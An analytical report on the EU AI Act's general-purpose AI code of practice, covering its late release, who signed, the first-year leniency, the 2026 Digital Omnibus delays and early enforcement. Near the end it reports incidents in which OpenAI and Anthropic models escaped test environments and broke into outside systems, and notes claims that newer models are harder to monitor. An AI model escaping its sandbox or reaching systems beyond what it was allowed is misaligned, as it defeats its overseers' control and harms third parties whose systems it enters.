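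A promise not to act in the autumn of 2025 also meant less than it sounds, because the Commission had no enforcement powers yet. Signatories could gain an easier relationship with their future regulator. Bertuzzi thought that in September the Commission might start sending requests for information to non-signatories and building a case, so that it could open a full investigation once its powers began. Companies could have ignored such requests until then, but few would have wanted to start by antagonizing their future regulator. Bertuzzi was unsure the Commission would follow through, because it had not enforced its other digital laws very forcefully.

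### What became of the end-2025 date

There is no sign that the Commission or the AI Board formally adopted the end of 2025 as the code's implementation date. That date was "being considered" on 3 July, and Regnier offered to discuss it the next day. A Commission web page described the implementation date as yet to be confirmed, according to PYMNTS's *European Commission Delays Release of AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025).

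When the code came out a week later, news reports no longer mentioned the date. Claims Journal's *EU Code of Practice to Help Form AI Rules* (2025) reported that the guidance would apply from 2 August, with enforcement a year later. According to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the AI Office invited providers to sign on 17 July and said it would list the signatories on 1 August, the day before the duties began.

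The date came up again in August, when Marcelin and Apraxine told members of the European Parliament that the timing of the code's implementation was open to discussion and that the Commission had suggested the end of 2025. Their source was the 4 July briefing, so this does not show that talks were still going on. The Act sets no start date for a code. The obvious place to set one would have been an implementing act approving the code, but they still described such an act as something the Commission "may" adopt.

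By then the December date had little purpose. The grace period Bertuzzi reported on 22 July gave signatories until full enforcement began in August 2026. That was seven months longer than the Commission had suggested at the start of July.

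## Twenty-three days to decide whether to sign

The Commission published the finished code on 10 July 2025, 23 days before the duties it explains began to apply to new models. The Act's timetable had allowed four times as long. Providers had to read the code, decide whether to sign, and prepare any model they planned to release in August.

A provider that wanted to be on the first public list of signatories had only two weeks. The AI Office issued its invitation and the signature form on 17 July, and the European Commission asked companies with models already on the market to sign before 1 August.

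### The documents, in the order they came out

The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for every provider of a general-purpose model and correspond to the duties in Article 53. The safety and security chapter matters mainly to the few providers whose models carry systemic risk under Article 55. The three chapters contain 12 commitments, according to CADE Project's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* (2025), six fewer than the March draft.

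Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes what signatories commit to. Under the transparency chapter, they keep a standard documentation form for their models, but regulators must request the information intended for them and state a legal basis. The copyright chapter requires signatories to respect paywalls when collecting material from the web and to keep their crawlers off sites known for publishing works without permission. Under the safety chapter, they estimate when their models might pass the highest risk tiers and set criteria for which systemic risks they will accept.

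The other documents followed over the next three weeks.

| Date | What came out | Days left before 2 August |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July | The code | 23 |
| 17 July | The invitation to sign and the signature form | 16 |
| 18 July | The guidelines on general-purpose models | 15 |
| 24 July | The template for the summary of training data | 9 |
| 1 August | The Commission's adequacy opinion and the first list of signatories | 1 |

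A company near the computing threshold, or one that had adapted someone else's model, needed the guidelines to find out whether it had obligations that the code covered. The guidelines also explain what signing means for a provider and what the Commission expected from 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). A provider that decided in the first week whether to sign had to do so without the guidelines.

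The template was more sensitive. On 13 July Luca Bertuzzi of MLex told Jahangir that officials had hinted it might not be ready by 2 August. He wondered how many providers would commit to the code before seeing the template, because even a summary of training data could expose a company to lawsuits from rightsholders and investigations by data protection authorities. He suspected that the Commission would wait until mid-August, when much of Europe is on holiday. The Commission published the template on 24 July, according to its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

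The template requires a provider to list the large public datasets it used and the top 10% of the web domains it scraped. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. Providers must also disclose whether they trained on data from users of their own services. The European Commission treats the template as mandatory for all providers, so a company could not avoid these disclosures by refusing to sign the code. The late template is therefore a weaker reason to hesitate over signing than Bertuzzi suggested.

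The short notice was a bigger problem for a company about to release a model, because the summary has to be public by the day of release. A company launching on 2 August had nine days to fill in the template. The Commission lets providers leave gaps where information is unavailable or too hard to retrieve, if they justify them, but only for models on the market before 2 August 2025.

The adequacy assessment came last, as the Commission had planned. MLex's *AI model providers see final draft of EU AI Act's code* (2025) reported on 10 July that the assessment would appear together with the first list of signatories. Companies that met the AI Office's request therefore had to sign before they knew whether the Commission would accept the code as a way to show compliance.

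In *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, Kroet (2025) expected the member states to approve the code as early as 22 July. The Commission published its opinion on 1 August, the day before the duties began. According to CADE Project, the Commission concluded that the code "adequately covers" Articles 53 and 55. It noted that the code has no formal performance indicators, but considered the reporting commitments sufficient for now. The AI Board was to issue a separate assessment, according to Digital Policy Alert. By 4 August, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed both the Commission and the Board as having confirmed the code.

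### What signing and refusing involved

To sign, somebody with the authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive, filled in a form and emailed it to the AI Office. If the code changes, the AI Office will invite signatories to sign the new version. A signatory can withdraw at any time, which made it less risky to sign before the adequacy assessment, since a company could leave if the code failed it.

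In return, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether a signatory follows the code, which is how signing is meant to deliver the promised reduction in paperwork. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, also expected signatories to face smaller fines.

A provider that refuses to sign must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they meet the Act's requirements. The European Commission suggests doing this with a gap analysis, which compares the provider's measures with those in the code. A provider that follows this suggestion still has to work through the code in detail. Providers that don't sign may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models for evaluation by the AI Office, for as long as those models exist.

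The Commission justifies the extra requests by saying it knows less about how non-signatories comply. That is a fair point, but the requests also make refusing to sign more burdensome. Bertuzzi reported on 1 August that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. "Forcing" is too strong, since Meta refused and kept the same legal duties as everyone else. But the companies did face pressure, because the public list would show which of them had not signed.

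It was unclear at first whether a company could sign only part of the code. Bertuzzi told Jahangir that this would be logical for a voluntary document, but he expected the Commission to allow it only as a last resort. The copyright measures would be meaningless if all the main providers opted out of them. The Commission did allow partial signing. According to its answers on signing, a provider that opts out of a chapter loses the benefits of the code for the duties in that chapter. A provider without a systemic-risk model can also sign the safety chapter voluntarily, if it specifies which of its models the measures will cover.

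### The terms for the first year

The AI Office promised signatories some leniency between 2 August 2025 and 2 August 2026. In its questions and answers on the final code, the European Commission said that if signatories "do not fully implement all commitments immediately after signing", the AI Office would not consider them to have broken their commitments or "reproach them for violating the AI Act". It would assume they were acting in good faith and help them find ways to comply fully. From 2 August 2026 the Commission would enforce all the duties with fines.

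The European Commission was more cautious on a separate page about signing. It wrote only that the AI Office would "not necessarily" treat such signatories as having broken their commitments, and it did not repeat the promise about violations of the Act. Its example of something that might take time was the cybersecurity measures in the safety chapter. This page is probably the later of the two, because it contains the instructions for signing, which the first page still describes as coming soon. The stronger promise was still on the Commission's website in July 2026, so a signatory could have cited it, but a careful lawyer would have planned around the weaker one.

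Both versions are open to interpretation. The phrase "immediately after signing" better fits a company that needs several months to improve its security than one that does nothing for eleven months. The Commission set no interim milestones.

The promise also covers only commitments in the code, which do not include the training summary. The European Commission describes the template as the only guidance for these summaries and says the code deals with other obligations. Read literally, the promise would not cover a signatory that released a new model in September 2025 without a summary.

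In *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the law firm William Fry said the terms might create a "two-tier system". It said signatories would be shielded from regulatory scrutiny for a year even if they didn't comply, while other providers would have no such protection. (The firm gives the end of the period as August 2025, but it was August 2026.) The difference was smaller than it sounds, because no fines were possible that year. The European Commission said the AI Office would work closely with providers in general, and "in particular" with signatories.

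The promise could become more valuable after the first year. If the Commission opened a case in late 2026 about a breach that began in autumn 2025, only a signatory could point out that the AI Office had agreed to treat those months as a period of good faith.

These terms offered Google most of what it had wanted in June, when it asked for grace periods to comply with the code and the guidelines. A signatory had up to a year to put the measures in place, far longer than the 69 days lost because the code was late. A signatory that missed a duty in the meantime would still be breaking the law, but the regulator had promised not to hold this against it.

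CCIA Europe and the heads of European companies had asked legislators to postpone the duties for everyone, and the company heads wanted a two-year delay. The Commission offered one year, without changing the law, and only to providers that signed the code. A company that objected to the code itself, as Meta did, could get the extra time only by agreeing to the measures it opposed.

Leniency also suited the AI Office, which would have struggled to check every signatory's measures in August 2025. Bertuzzi told Jahangir that the Commission had spent almost a year looking for a manager for its AI safety unit and had not yet found a lead scientist.

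### Who decided early and who waited

Within eleven days of the code's publication, three of the main providers had committed to signing it. Google and xAI announced their decisions in the last three days of July.

| Provider | Public decision | Date | Not yet published at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Sign | By 11 July | Signature form, guidelines, template, adequacy opinion |
| OpenAI | Sign, if the AI Board approved the text | 11 July | Signature form, guidelines, template, adequacy opinion |
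| Meta | Refuse | 18 July | Template, adequacy opinion |
| Microsoft | "Likely" to sign; on the first list | 18 July | Template, adequacy opinion |
| Anthropic | Sign | 21 July | Template, adequacy opinion |
| Google | Sign in full | 30 July | Adequacy opinion |
| xAI | Sign the safety and security chapter only | 31 July | Adequacy opinion |
| Amazon | On the first list | By 1 August | Depends on when it signed |

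Mistral was the first leading developer to commit to signing, about a week after its chief executive joined the appeal for a two-year pause. The two positions are compatible, since a company can prefer a later start and still choose the easiest way to comply with the law as it stands.

**OpenAI** followed on 11 July, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The assessment was still missing, so OpenAI made its signature conditional on the AI Board approving the current version. In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, the company said signing reinforced safety and transparency measures it already had, such as its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it deploys its most advanced models safely, and the reports it publishes with major releases. It also wanted to expand in Europe. In the same statement, it offered to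 work with governments on data centres, education and funds for start-ups, and asked for compliance to be as simple as possible for smaller businesses.

**Microsoft** was less definite. Its president, Brad Smith, told Reuters on 18 July, "I think it's likely we will sign. We need to read the documents." Foo (2025), in *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines*, also quotes him welcoming the AI Office's direct contact with industry. Smith may have meant the guidelines, which came out that day, or the code itself. If he meant the code, one of the world's largest companies had not finished reading it after eight days. (Foo also wrote that OpenAI and Mistral had already signed, though OpenAI had only announced that it intended to.)

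Meta refused on the same day. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote on LinkedIn that the code "introduces a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and that its measures went far beyond the Act. The company's position had not changed since February. LatestLY reports that Kaplan also mentioned the company heads' appeal to "Stop the Clock". He said Meta shared their concern that "over-reach" would slow the development and use of advanced models in Europe and hold back companies that wanted to build on them.

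**Anthropic** announced on 21 July that it intended to sign the code "after review", according to CADE Project's *Anthropic to sign EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). It planned to sign because it believed the code advanced transparency, safety and accountability. It also said that the code's safety frameworks build on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it uses to manage risks as its models become more capable. Anthropic had revised that policy several times in less than two years and wanted the code to stay just as flexible, since the industry was still working out how to assess systemic risks.

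**Google** took 20 days. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, it said it hoped the code would give Europeans access to secure, first-rate AI tools as they became available. It considered the final version better for innovation than the early drafts, but still worried about departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and requirements that might expose trade secrets. MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) reports that the company would opt out of nothing despite these reservations.

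xAI, Elon Musk's company, announced on 31 July that it would sign the safety and security chapter. In *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, Shah (2025) reports that the company supported AI safety but considered other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach. Because it signed only one chapter, xAI has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Bertuzzi's fear that the large providers would all drop the copyright chapter did not come true, since only xAI signed the code in part.

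**Amazon** appeared on the first list with the other large signatories.

The dates don't suggest that companies were waiting for a particular document. Mistral and OpenAI committed before the guidelines or the template came out. Google had the guidelines for twelve days and the template for six before it announced a decision. Meta and xAI objected to the code's content when they rejected all or part of it, and neither cited a lack of time. A later deadline would not have removed their objections unless the text had also been rewritten.

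### Was the window too short?

Industry associations thought companies had too little time. Boniface de Champris of CCIA Europe said on the day of publication that "with so little time left, companies are left in the dark". Andrews reports that he wanted more time to finish the remaining documents and a fair period to comply. CCIA Europe also said the code "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers", according to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice* (2025), and thought the rules on copyright complaints and opt-outs had got worse since the previous draft.

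Marco Leto Barone of the Information Technology Industry Council, another trade association, told Andrews that the guidelines had to give companies enough time to implement the rules. When the guidelines came out eight days later, the Commission kept the August date and offered to cooperate during the first year.

The main reply was that providers had helped write the code. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen called it "co-designed by AI stakeholders". The European Commission said the experts had worked through more than 1,600 written submissions and feedback from 40 workshops. Brando Benifei, the Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, told Andrews that model providers had won important concessions, "so there's no excuse not to uphold the Code".

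Large providers probably also saw the final text before everyone else. Benifei and four other members of the European Parliament complained to the Commission that most providers had reportedly received the full final draft, while Parliament had not been consulted on significant late changes. The AI Office had invited leading companies to see the final version on 2 July. If they received the full text that day, they had 31 days before the duties began.

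A company that had followed the drafts still could not know exactly what it would have to sign. The experts had cut a third of the commitments since March, and the members of Parliament objected that the Commission had allowed measures on public transparency to be removed at the last minute. Most of these changes made the code less demanding, so a company that had prepared for the March draft would often have done more than it needed to, though CCIA Europe considered copyright an exception.

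The criticism is more convincing for smaller providers. A company that had not taken part in the workshops first saw the final text on 10 July, learned on 18 July whether its model counted, and got the template on 24 July. Few small companies have a legal team that can work through all three documents in midsummer. They were also the least likely to need the code's longest chapter, because most of the code's safety measures apply only to models with systemic risk.

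Providers did not have to decide by 1 August either. The European Commission asked those with a model on the market to sign before that date, but it stated that there was no deadline. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that they "needed to sign" by then. A company that waited until November would have missed the first list and three months of the promised leniency. During those months, it would have had to give the AI Office its own explanation of how it complied for any new model, but it could not have been fined.

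The short window was a greater problem for compliance than for signing. A provider could sign late, or sign in July and withdraw later, but the only way to postpone the duties for a model planned for August was to delay its release.

### From 26 signatories to 21

The first list, published on 1 August 2025, had 26 names, with xAI listed separately. In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 names, plus xAI.

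| | Signatories |
|---|---|
| On both lists (18) | Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Amazon, Anthropic, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, OpenAI, Pleias, ServiceNow, Writer |
| Only on the list of August 2025 (8) | Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, Re-AuditIA, Virtuo Turing |
| Only on the list of September 2026 (3) | AI Studio Delta, Black Forest Labs, LINAGORA |
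| Safety and security chapter only, on both lists | xAI |

Companies could still sign later, but only three names on the 2026 list are new, which suggests that the rush in July 2025 had not kept many willing providers away. Meta is still not on the list. One of the new signatories, Black Forest Labs, had joined the company heads in asking for a two-year pause, as had Mistral, so the two signatories of that letter that clearly provide general-purpose models both ended up signing the code.

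In April 2026 the European Commission listed 28 signatories, including Black Forest Labs and LINAGORA, with a company called re-inventa in place of Re-AuditIA. By 1 August 2026, the day before the Commission could start to impose fines, the list was back to the 21 names it had in September. Eight names had disappeared in less than four months, none of them a major developer.

The Commission has not explained why. The companies may have withdrawn, as they were free to do, or the AI Office may have removed those that did not provide a general-purpose model. The AI Office had also invited potential future providers to sign, so being on the list did not prove that a company had such a model on the market. A company without one would have had no duties under Articles 53 and 55, and little reason to remain a signatory once enforcement began.

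## What was later postponed and what was not

Virkkunen had promised a decision on the high-risk rules by the end of August 2025, but on 29 August the Commission was still considering a postponement. It announced its choice on 19 November, when it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI. The resulting law delayed the high-risk duties by 12 or 16 months and left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged.

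### From Denmark's push to the Commission's proposal

Denmark took over the Council presidency in July 2025 and kept pressing for a pause, as Standerski had hoped. Its digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, said on 10 October that a pause was legitimate because the standards for high-risk systems were late. "It's our fault if we're not ready," she added, according to Stieffatre in *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*. In July, civil-society groups had blamed industry for the same delay. Czechia, Lithuania, Finland and Portugal also supported pausing parts of the Act, but the Commission still showed little interest in reopening it.

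In June Czechia had wanted two more years for every part of the Act that did not yet apply, but by autumn the debate had narrowed to high-risk systems. At a round table on 22 September, some governments asked for a suspension of the high-risk duties and stressed that it should be limited and targeted. CDT Europe, a digital rights group that reported on the discussion, called the idea a "vicious circle" because governments that expect a pause may delay appointing the authorities meant to enforce the rules, and the lack of authorities then becomes another reason for a pause.

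One figure gives some support to this worry. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which body would be their single contact point for market surveillance, although the deadline was 2 August 2025. The figure comes from a European Parliament briefing cited by 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. But many governments had missed the deadline before the Commission proposed anything, so the prospect of a pause can explain only part of the delay.

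The Commission's proposal combined the two approaches that Standerski had struggled to reconcile in June. The high-risk duties would start some months after the Commission confirmed that the standards and other tools were available, but no later than 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as sorting job applications, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Commission did not propose delaying Articles 53 and 55. In the text accompanying its proposal, it listed the code of practice, the guidelines and the templates among the measures that "build clarity" about the rules. CCIA Europe welcomed the delay for high-risk systems but wanted "bolder" changes. Euronews (2025) reports that it regretted that the Commission had not raised the computing threshold for systemic risk or changed how the copyright provisions apply outside the EU. Both complaints concerned the content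 of the general-purpose rules, which by then had applied for more than three months.

Agustín Reyna, head of the consumer organisation BEUC, called the proposal deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech". That describes the pause itself poorly. Large technology companies build some high-risk systems, but so do manufacturers, banks and employers, and the duties that fall most heavily on the largest AI developers stayed in place.

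### A deal that nearly came too late

Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026. On 28 April its negotiators met the Council's for 12 hours of talks, which ended early the next morning without a deal. According to Bracy's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*, both sides had already agreed on the new dates. They disagreed about AI in products such as medical devices and toys.

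The AI Act lists the EU's product laws in two sections of an annex. Manufacturers of products covered by Section A must meet both the Act's high-risk requirements and the product law. For products covered by Section B, those requirements apply only through the product law. Parliament wanted to move product laws from Section A to Section B, but the Council resisted.

Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, supported easier rules for industrial AI, and Siemens wanted an end to "double regulation". DigitalEurope, an industry association, estimated the avoidable compliance costs at up to €31 billion. Brando Benifei, again Parliament's lead negotiator on AI, objected that moving all these laws would split the Act into twelve separate compliance regimes.

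When the talks broke down, the original deadline for listed high-risk uses was 95 days away. Parliament and the Council both wanted to postpone it, but if they failed to agree on the product laws in time, the duties would still start on that date, without the standards in place. Kim van Sparrentak, the Dutch Green who had opposed any pause in June 2025, now warned that European companies that "did their homework" faced chaos. Laura Caroli feared that the dispute would undermine the work on standards as well as the new law.

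This risk arose because the Commission combined the new dates with the changes to content in one proposal, rather than proposing the dates in a separate law as it had for the sustainability rules. A dispute over toys and machines therefore held up a delay that almost none of the negotiators opposed.

Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, according to Toolmint's *EU Reaches Provisional Agreement on the "Digital Omnibus"* (2026). The European Parliament approved the text on 16 June, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the Council followed on 29 June. The law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. It took 250 days from proposal to entry into force, five times as long as the sustainability pause took.

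The compromise moved only machinery to Section B. For the other product laws in Section A, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where companies can skip AI Act requirements because the product law already protects people equally well.

### The new dates

The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), replaces the Commission's conditional start with fixed dates.

| Duties | Original date | Date since July 2026 | Delay |
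|---|---|---|---|
| New general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | None |
| Commission's power to fine model providers | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | None |
| General-purpose models on the market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 | None |
| High-risk systems, listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk systems, regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
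| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |

The European Parliament and Council also added a ban to the Act. Since 2 December 2026, it has prohibited AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. A developer breaks the ban only if the system is intended to produce such material or lacks reasonable safeguards against it.

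For some high-risk systems, the delay could last much longer than 16 months. Systems on the market before the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. A company that first sells a recruitment tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same version without meeting the high-risk requirements. Under the old timetable, it would have needed to launch the tool before August 2026. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

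Fixed dates are easier to plan around, but if the tools are late, companies could again have little time to use them before their duties begin, as in 2025. Legislators wrote in the preamble that the Commission should have the supporting measures ready "in due time", but did not specify what happens if it doesn't. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how companies should monitor high-risk systems after selling them, again with no consequence for missing the date. This deadline falls 91 days before the duties for listed uses begin, close to the 92 days that the Act had allowed between the deadline for the code of practice and the start of the general-purpose duties.

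By November 2026 the Commission was already consulting on a template for assessing risks to fundamental rights, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Some users of high-risk systems must carry out these assessments from December 2027.

### What the law changed for model providers

Legislators changed very little for providers of general-purpose models. They did not amend the threshold for systemic risk, the duties in Articles 53 and 55, the Commission's powers to investigate providers or the fines in Article 101. They rewrote only one paragraph of the article on codes of practice, which covers how the Commission monitors and assesses a code. The Act therefore still contains the sentence requiring codes to be ready by 2 May 2025, more than a year after the Commission missed that date.

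Two smaller changes affect models. Providers may now process sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct serious bias in a model. Legislators also introduced a fine for companies that supply a model for use in a high-risk system without a written agreement on what information and technical help the system's provider will get. The duty to make this agreement belongs to the high-risk chapter, so it starts on that chapter's postponed dates.

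The larger change is that the AI Office now has sole responsibility for supervising an AI system if the same company, or another company in its group, developed the underlying model. ChatGPT, for example, comes under the AI Office because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the model, but a bank that builds its own chatbot on OpenAI's model remains under national supervision. The AI Office also supervises AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. Exceptions include AI in regulated products and critical infrastructure.

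For these systems, the AI Office can inspect a company's premises in the EU, accept binding promises to change a product, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover until it complies. This partly addresses the start-ups' fear of 27 different regulators, but mostly for companies large enough to develop their own models. National authorities still oversee the high-risk systems that most signatories of the 3 July letter build or use.

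### How much of the July letter came true

The law took effect 389 days after the company heads asked for their two-year pause.

| Part of the Act | What the letter asked for | What the law granted | Delay | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose duties | Start in August 2027 | Nothing | None | None given; the Commission regarded the code and guidelines as giving clarity |
| High-risk duties, listed uses | Start in August 2028 | Start on 2 December 2027 | 16 months | Late standards, guidance and national authorities |
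| High-risk duties, regulated products | No separate date | Start on 2 August 2028 | 12 months | The same |
| Content of the rules | "Further simplification" | Narrower high-risk rules for products, simpler paperwork for smaller companies | Not applicable | Overlapping laws and compliance costs |

The signatories got two thirds of the delay they wanted for listed high-risk uses. Legislators also addressed both overlaps that the German industry association ZVEI had described in June 2025. They narrowed the Act's definition of a safety component and moved machinery under its own law. A wireless device is also no longer high-risk merely because its radio signals need an outside check.

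One interpretation is that the Commission kept to its refusal to pause the Act where the compliance tools arrived. The general-purpose duties stayed on schedule because the code came out before they began, while the high-risk duties were postponed because the standards had not arrived. This matches the condition Standerski set in June 2025 and the grounds in the preamble of the EU's law.

The other interpretation is that the Commission only put off a concession it was going to make anyway. Its spokesman ruled out a pause, and 138 days later the Commission proposed moving the high-risk deadline. Virkkunen had been talking about a possible delay since June, and nothing about the standards changed enough between July and November to explain a change of mind.

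The second interpretation is more convincing for high-risk systems. The refusal to delay those rules was never firm, and companies that kept pressing were right to expect a later date. But the Commission and the legislators did not delay the fines for model providers, which were due to start six days after the new law took effect. Legislators also left the general-purpose rules alone, although they had eight months to change them and CCIA Europe was still asking for changes. This suggests that they were not simply giving way to pressure and that the arrival of the code did matter.

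The Commission did not apply its test evenly, though. Virkkunen had said companies should have a year to comply once the high-risk standards were final, while model providers had 23 days between the publication of the final code and the start of their duties. The informal leniency made up most of the difference, but only for providers that signed the code.

### The year before fines

Signatories of the code set up a Signatory Taskforce to help them apply it consistently. The AI Office chairs it, and the European Commission publishes its rules of procedure and member list in a document called the Vademecum. The taskforce is useful because the code leaves many details to signatories, such as which systemic risks they will accept. It also gives them regular contact with the officials who may later investigate them. Companies outside the code, such as Meta, have to settle the same questions with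 the AI Office on their own.

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office took a very cooperative approach in the first year. The Commission had promised signatories this approach in July 2025.

Compliance was uneven. Many providers published only a sketchy summary of their training data or none at all, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The late template might excuse a poor summary in September 2025, but it doesn't explain why some were still missing a year later. More likely, providers held back because nobody could be fined yet and a detailed summary can help rightsholders sue.

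The Commission's powers over model providers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, order changes, restrict a model's availability in the EU and impose fines, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The AI Office opened separate channels for complaints from the public, complaints from companies that build on a model, and whistleblowers. It had also found a lead scientific adviser, expertise it had lacked a year earlier. But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

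### The first requests for information

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission did not write to every such developer, because it had already been in close contact with some.

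The Commission sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published the training-data form or had not answered earlier informal questions. If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send another request, and ignoring that one can lead to a fine.

Two incidents that summer became the main test of the new powers. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained access to the systems of three outside organisations. *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX, says the Commission had asked both companies for information by 9 October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the AI Office made the requests because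 it found the documents the companies had voluntarily supplied insufficient.

The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor. In early December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By 6 December 2026 the Commission had not announced a formal investigation or a fine under the general-purpose rules.

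OpenAI and Anthropic were included in the first serious inquiry even though both had signed the code in full. In July 2025, Luca Bertuzzi had expected the Commission to start building cases against companies that refused to sign.

The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and both breaches happened during tests. Lawyers therefore dispute how far the Act reaches, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission's guidelines somewhat support that argument because they treat later work on a model as part of the same model's lifecycle, but they can't override an exemption in the Act.

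OpenAI could also object that when it disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, the Commission could not yet impose fines, although the duties in Article 55 already applied. July also fell within the AI Office's year of leniency for signatories. That leniency was meant for companies still putting measures in place, so it is a weak defence eleven months after signing, but the Commission would still have to explain why it didn't apply.

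In an open letter to EU leaders, the AI policy groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked the Commission to use all its powers, including fines and the removal of models from the market. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk, they also warned that the strictest duties rely on providers' declarations about themselves, which the EU needs the capacity to check. The AI Office will find it difficult to check them with 36 people in its evaluation unit.

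If legislators had granted the pause the company heads requested, Article 55 would not have applied to any model until August 2027. The Commission could still have asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents, but it could not have enforced any obligations under that article or threatened the companies with a fine.
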